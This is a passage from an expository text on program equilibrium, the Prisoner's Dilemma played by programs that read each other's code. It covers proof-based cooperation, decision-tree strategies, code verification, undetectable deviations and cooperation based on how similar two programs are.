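Duclaux and colleagues report that the set of fully cooperative equilibria doesn't change in this case, but their payoffs imply it shrinks. Suppose one author chooses CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and FairBot(k) with probability 1/3. DBot now earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against FairBot(k), an average of 8/3, so the other author would switch to DBot. To prevent this, an author can choose CooperateBot at most three times as often as TitForTatBot. The mix with FairBot(k) at 1/9 just meets this condition, so the bound of 1/9 still holds.

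The results also depend on which programs are in the library. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other libraries, again assuming that the certificates are too long. All had equilibria with the same three probabilities of mutual cooperation. Removing CupodBot(k) changed little. Adding CupodTrollBot(k) and a similar program, DupocTrollBot(k), which defects only against FairBot(k), reduced the share of populations that reached full cooperation to 97.5 percent. DupocTrollBot(k) cooperates even with DefectBot, so DefectBot scores 3 against it, while FairBot(k) scores 0. In populations where FairBot(k) became rare, it recovered very slowly because it gained only from meeting copies of itself.

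When CIMCIC(k) and its transpose were also added, every population cooperated again, but cooperation no longer required FairBot(k). CIMCIC(k) cannot be exploited and cooperates with its own copy, so two authors who both submit it are in a fully cooperative equilibrium without FairBot(k). The same would be true of CliqueBot, which is in none of the four libraries.

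## What an opponent needs in order to check a claim

FairBot(k) receives only its opponent's source code and has to find any proof itself. A programmer can make a claim easier to check by writing the program in a simpler language or by supplying the proof with the code. An opponent can also check a claim without the full source code, as long as the information it receives depends on how the program behaves.

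### Strategies written as decision trees

*Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) replaces programs with decision trees. At each branching point a player has two moves, and each branch has a *guard*, a condition on what the players do. The two guards are opposites, so exactly one is true once all the moves are fixed. A guard can refer to earlier moves, as in Tit For Tat, and also to simultaneous and later ones, including the player's own. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, each player needs only one condition and cooperates if it is true.

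These conditions can depend on each other in a circle, so the strategies can't always be run step by step. Van der Hoek and colleagues define which combinations of moves count as outcomes. A combination is *coherent* if the condition for every branch the players take is true. An earlier version of their paper calls such outcomes "stable".

In one example, each player cooperates if and only if the other does. If both cooperate, both conditions are true, so both moves are justified. If both defect, both conditions are false, so both moves are again justified. If only Row cooperates, Row's condition is false, so Row should have defected and the combination isn't coherent. The table gives this example and others from the paper, with Row's move first.

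| Row cooperates exactly if | Column cooperates exactly if | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Row defects | Any condition | None |
| Always | Never | CD |
| Column cooperates | Row cooperates | CC, DD |
| Both cooperate | At least one cooperates | CC, DC, DD |
| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | CC, CD, DC, DD |

No halting program can satisfy "I cooperate if and only if my opponent cooperates with me", but a decision tree satisfies it by definition, because only combinations of moves that make it true count as outcomes. If Row copies Column and Column does the opposite of Row, no combination is coherent, so the rules have to specify what happens. If both players make the claim, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent and nothing selects between them, whereas two FairBots' proof searches lead them to cooperate.

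When a strategy is written as a condition on the players' moves, its wording doesn't matter. Van der Hoek and colleagues replace "Row cooperates" with "it is not the case that Row doesn't cooperate" and get the same outcomes, whereas the same kind of change would make CliqueBot defect. In a one-round game, a condition is either true or false for each of the four combinations of moves, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 different conditions. A reader can learn everything about a strategy by trying all four combinations. For example, if Row's condition is false when Row cooperates and Column defects, Row never gets 0 in a coherent outcome. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this kind of check, because the language can't express arbitrary computations.

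For longer games, the corresponding technique is *model checking*, in which an algorithm tests whether a property holds by going through a finite description of everything a system can do.

### The cost of finding an outcome

An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a given combination of moves is coherent. Deciding whether any coherent combination exists is *NP-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. When each player makes one move, the number of combinations grows from four with two players to more than a billion with 30.

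The proof turns any logical formula into a game. Each variable in the formula becomes a player who may choose "true" or "false", because either choice justifies itself. One further player stays idle exactly if the formula is false and this player acts. This player can never coherently stay idle, since that would require acting, and can coherently act only if the formula is true. The game therefore has a coherent outcome exactly if some choice of values makes the formula true.

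The problem becomes easy if no decision depends on itself, directly or through other decisions. One can then settle the decisions that depend on no others, next those that depend only on these, and so on. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that this case has exactly one coherent outcome. The case includes all strategies that only react to earlier moves, such as Tit For Tat.

Conditions that refer to future rounds can be circular. Suppose that Row plays Tit For Tat for several rounds, and that Column always defects if Row defects in any round, past or future, and otherwise always cooperates. Both programs can consistently cooperate in every round. Column can also consistently defect in every round while Row cooperates in the first and defects afterwards, because Column's first defection makes Row defect in the second round, which meets Column's condition for defecting. Van der Hoek and colleagues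 list only the cooperative outcome for this pair, but the other outcome also satisfies every guard.

### Attaching a proof

Programmers can keep using a general-purpose language if they find the proof themselves. Cousin it's program tries every proof up to a length limit, whereas checking a finished proof takes only one pass through it. A commenter on Cousin it's post *AI cooperation in practice* therefore suggested that programs give each other their proofs. A programmer usually knows why their program behaves as it does, so they can write the proof once and attach it in every match.

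A proof that A cooperates with B would have to mention B, whose text A's author may not have. The commenter avoided this with a claim that concerns A alone. Each program receives its opponent's code and attached proof, and cooperates if they pass a test called ChecksOut:

ChecksOut(code, proof) is true if the proof shows that the code cooperates whenever it receives a pair (c, p) for which ChecksOut(c, p) is true.

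This definition is circular, because ChecksOut appears in it. The commenter's repair starts with a test that has a blank to fill in:

1. Let SeedChecksOut(code, proof, X) be true if the proof shows that the code cooperates with every pair (c, p) for which program X answers "true" when given c, p and X's own text.
2. Let ChecksOut(code, proof) be SeedChecksOut(code, proof, X), where X is the text of SeedChecksOut.

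The first line mentions only X, so it isn't circular. When X is SeedChecksOut's own text, "X answers 'true' when given c, p and X's own text" means the same as "ChecksOut(c, p) is true". Peters and Szentes's contracts refer to themselves in the same way.

Suppose A and B both use this test. A's code cooperates whenever the test succeeds, so A's author can prove the required claim in a few lines, and so can B's. Each program then checks the other's proof, accepts it and cooperates. They satisfy the same kind of guarantee as Reasonable programs, but neither has to search for a proof, and the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

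If the proof system is sound, B's proof guarantees that B cooperates with every program whose proof passes the test. A is therefore safe if its author attached a valid proof. If the author forgets, A still accepts B's proof and cooperates, but B finds no valid proof from A and defects, so A's author gets 0.

Program A also defects quickly. FairBot(k) must try every text up to its limit before it defects against DefectBot, while A checks only the one text that DefectBot's author attached. An attached proof can also be far longer than any a search could reach. A cooperates with CooperateBot if its author attaches a proof that it always cooperates, and defects otherwise.

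Like FairBot(k), A defects against its own contrary program no matter what proof that program's author attaches, because a valid proof would make its conclusion false.

Another participant pointed out that authors can write the self-reference in many ways that differ only in their text, and asked why programs using different versions would cooperate. The commenter conceded that they wouldn't. Suppose A uses a version called ChecksOut₁ and B uses ChecksOut₂. To pass B's test, A's author would have to prove that A cooperates with everything that passes ChecksOut₂. But B and its proof pass ChecksOut₂, and A defects against B because A requires a proof about ChecksOut₁. The statement A's author needs is therefore false, so a sound system can't prove it.

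The commenter concluded that the proposal was another form of self-recognition, that it also needed compatible proof systems, and that it was at most a way to save time. The first point concedes slightly too much, because two copies of CliqueBot must match completely, while here only the definition of the test has to match, and CooperateBot passes without containing the test. Programmers who can't communicate would still have to write exactly the same text for ChecksOut. FairBots don't need that agreement, but they have to search for a proof.

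### Making sure the right code runs

A proof about an opponent's source code is useless if the opponent runs different code. The rules assume a trustworthy referee who gives each program the code its opponent actually runs. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such referee, so the source-code version is a different game, and it is a useful model only where something can do the referee's job.

Suppose that Column displays CliqueBot's text but runs DefectBot with probability r. Row gets 3(1 − r) on average by submitting CliqueBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot, so CliqueBot is better if r is below 2/3. But if nobody can detect the switch, Column gains 1 by making it every time, and Row can gain 1 by doing the same.

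The displayed text can be genuine and still mislead if the two machines interpret it differently. Suppose the code 04 means "continue here if the two values are equal" on one machine and "continue here if they are not equal" on the other. Two copies of CliqueBot in machine code then make opposite moves. Both compare the texts, which match, but one cooperates while the other takes the wrong branch and defects. A proof about a program's behaviour therefore needs a correct description of the machine or compiler as well as the text.

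Random inspections may not establish what a machine does, because components that each look harmless can together form a back door. An inspector may therefore have to examine the whole system. Engineers could design hardware to make its behavior easier to prove, but it might be slower or more expensive. No general solution exists, even though governments already worry about back doors in their computers.

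Tim Freeman suggested a method known as proof by construction, in which both parties supervise the building of a new machine that runs the agreed code, and the original player then hands everything over to it. Some existing processors can issue a signed statement of which code they have loaded. With such a statement, an opponent has to rely on the hardware working as its manufacturer describes, rather than on the other author's honesty.

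### Deviations that an opponent can't detect

An author who can display one program and run another can change a move without affecting anything the opponent receives. Duclaux and colleagues study this possibility for a finite set of programs, each of which receives a *view* of its opponent instead of the opponent's text. A view lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. Fully informative views give the actual opponent probability 1, while uninformative views are the same for every opponent.

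An author has *undetectable deviations* if, for every program p they might submit, every view v that p might receive and every move x, there is a program r such that:

- the opponent receives the same view of r as of p;
- r plays x when it receives v.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both programs' authors have undetectable deviations, program equilibria can support only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary game.

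1. Let v be p's view of q, and choose any move x. By the definition, p's author can switch to a program r that gives q the same view as p does and plays x when it receives v.
2. The view that q receives hasn't changed, so q still plays b. The author who switched now gets the payoff for playing x against b.
3. In an equilibrium, this can't be more than the payoff for playing a against b. Since x could be any move, a is a best reply to b.
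4. The same argument with the authors exchanged shows that b is a best reply to a, so the two moves are an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

Conversely, two programs that ignore their views of each other and play an ordinary equilibrium always form a program equilibrium. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome left in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The theorem assumes that each author submits a single program. If authors may instead choose at random, some cooperation is still possible. For example, suppose programs learn only their opponent's colour, which is red, blue or white. The white programs are CooperateBot and DefectBot. One red program cooperates only with red, and the other cooperates with every colour except red. The two blue programs are built in the same way. Both authors can deviate undetectably, because the two programs of each colour always make opposite moves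 against any given opponent.

Suppose each author tosses a coin to choose between the red program that cooperates only with red and the blue program that cooperates only with blue. The colours match half the time, so each author gets (3 + 1)/2 = 2 on average. An author who switches to the other red program gets 4 against red and 0 against blue, which is also 2 on average. The other blue program does equally well, and a white program gets at most 1. Neither author gains by switching, yet the programs cooperate in half the matches.

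Programs can often deviate in ways that tests can't detect. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of an opponent that sees only how a program plays on a list of test inputs. The program's author can change the program's moves on all other inputs without affecting the test results. Testing deters this only if the inputs in the real match are indistinguishable from test inputs. TitForTatBot's single test against CooperateBot doesn't meet this condition.

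With two possible moves, undetectable deviations can exist only if every view an opponent can have of a program fits at least two programs. If every program gives the opponent a different view, as happens when opponents read the full text, a program's author cannot deviate undetectably.

### Cooperation at different levels of transparency

Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information the eight programs in their library needed to cooperate. Each program works out how it would play against every candidate in its view, then adds up the probabilities of the candidates it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least α, its *caution*.

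The views give more probability to programs that resemble the actual opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways:

- **By behaviour:** they counted the opponents in the library against which two programs make different moves.
- **By text:** they counted the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

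Suppose every difference in behaviour halves a candidate's weight. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, it then assigns a probability of 1/2 to FairBot, 1/8 each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CupodBot, and 1/8 in total to the other four programs. FairBot would cooperate with FairBot, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to 0.64, so it cooperates with its copy if α is 0.6 but defects if α is 0.7. FairBot can now be exploited, because its proofs are about the candidates and the actual opponent may be a different one.

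*Transparency* runs from 0 to 1 and measures the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent that drawing one candidate from the view would remove, on average. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A transparency of 0.48 leaves 1.56 bits, about as much as a choice among three equally likely programs.

The table shows the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists. Duclaux and colleagues tested transparency in steps of 0.01.

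| Caution α | Resemblance by behaviour | Resemblance by text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation remained possible at every level of transparency above the threshold. Mutual defection was always an equilibrium too, but every simulated population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation, and none below it did. At α = 1, the programs need full transparency because at any lower level all eight candidates have some probability, and only CooperateBot would cooperate with all of them.

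Below the threshold, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred when resemblance depended on behaviour, at transparencies of 0.03 for α = 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 for α = 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 for α = 0.9. These populations cycled among CupodBot, FairBot, EBot and TitForTatBot without settling, and both programs cooperated in about 20 percent of matches.

All these results assume that FairBot(k) can't prove within its limit that DBot and EBot cooperate with it. If it can, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above them where full cooperation isn't possible.

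The thresholds depend heavily on how the programs use their views. A program receives the whole list of probabilities, not one draw from it, and the most likely candidate is always the actual opponent if transparency is above 0. A program that used only the most likely candidate would play as if it had the full text. The programs defect at low transparency because their rule also counts all the other candidates. The theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't explain this defection, because each of the eight programs produces a different view.

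### Programs that learn only how similar they are

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that programs can cooperate when each observes only a single number measuring how different the two programs are. This number depends on both programs, whereas the views that Duclaux and colleagues use depend only on the opponent.

In the main example, each program's author chooses a threshold θ, and the program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most θ. The observed difference is the distance between the two thresholds plus noise, which is drawn independently for each program and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4. The first program then cooperates if its noise is at most 1/4, and the second if its noise is at most 1/2, so they cooperate with probabilities 1/4 and 1/2.

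If both authors choose a threshold of 1, the distance is 0 and both programs always cooperate. Their payoffs are the same as those used here, so each author gets 3. Suppose that one author lowers the threshold to 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/2:

- The author's own program cooperates if δ plus its noise is at most 1 − δ, which has probability 1 − 2δ.
- The opponent cooperates if δ plus its noise is at most 1, which has probability 1 − δ.
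- A player gets 1 for defecting and 3 if the other player cooperates, so the author's expected payoff is 2δ + 3(1 − δ) = 3 − δ.

Lowering the threshold thus reduces the author's payoff by δ. Lowering it further reduces the payoff more, because the author's program already defects every time while the opponent cooperates less and less. Raising it above 1 also makes the opponent defect more often, and the author gains nothing. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium. Every change of threshold is a detectable deviation, because it shifts the differences that the opponent observes.

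The two programmers still have to coordinate on a threshold. Any two equal thresholds between 0 and 1 form an equilibrium, and a lower threshold means less cooperation. It is also an equilibrium for both thresholds to be 0 or less, in which case both programs always defect. The possible equilibria also depend on the type of noise. If mutual cooperation is worth 2, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3, and the noise follows a normal distribution, equilibrium thresholds can't be above the mean of the noise, so two copies cooperate at most half the time.

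Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such signals. For any outcome in which the players choose their moves independently and each gets at least their minimax payoff, some measure of difference makes that outcome an equilibrium. The measure needs only two values, 0 if the players submitted the planned pair of programs and 1 otherwise. Each program plays its planned strategy if it receives 0 and punishes its opponent if it receives 1. This is Tennenholtz's scheme, except that something other than the programs compares them.

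A measure built for a particular outcome need not match the ordinary idea of similarity. For example, it could support payoffs of 3.4 and 1.8 by assigning 0 to two different programs and 1 to two copies of either. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also consider measures that treat the players symmetrically, are lowest for copies, and reveal little when programs are very different. In symmetric games where payoffs are sums of separate contributions from each player, such as this Prisoner's Dilemma, these measures rule out unequal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. If payoffs were unequal, the player with the lower payoff could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

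An experiment trained two neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma to test whether programs could learn to cooperate in this way. In this game, mutual cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns improving their play against each other. All 26 runs that started from random networks ended at or close to mutual defection.

In another 28 runs, each network first practised against copies of itself and against random networks, which taught it to cooperate at small differences and defect at large ones. In 26 of these runs, the two networks then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, and the two players' payoffs differed by only 0.04 on average. The networks had cooperated almost fully after practising, but they lost part of that cooperation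 once they began to train against each other.
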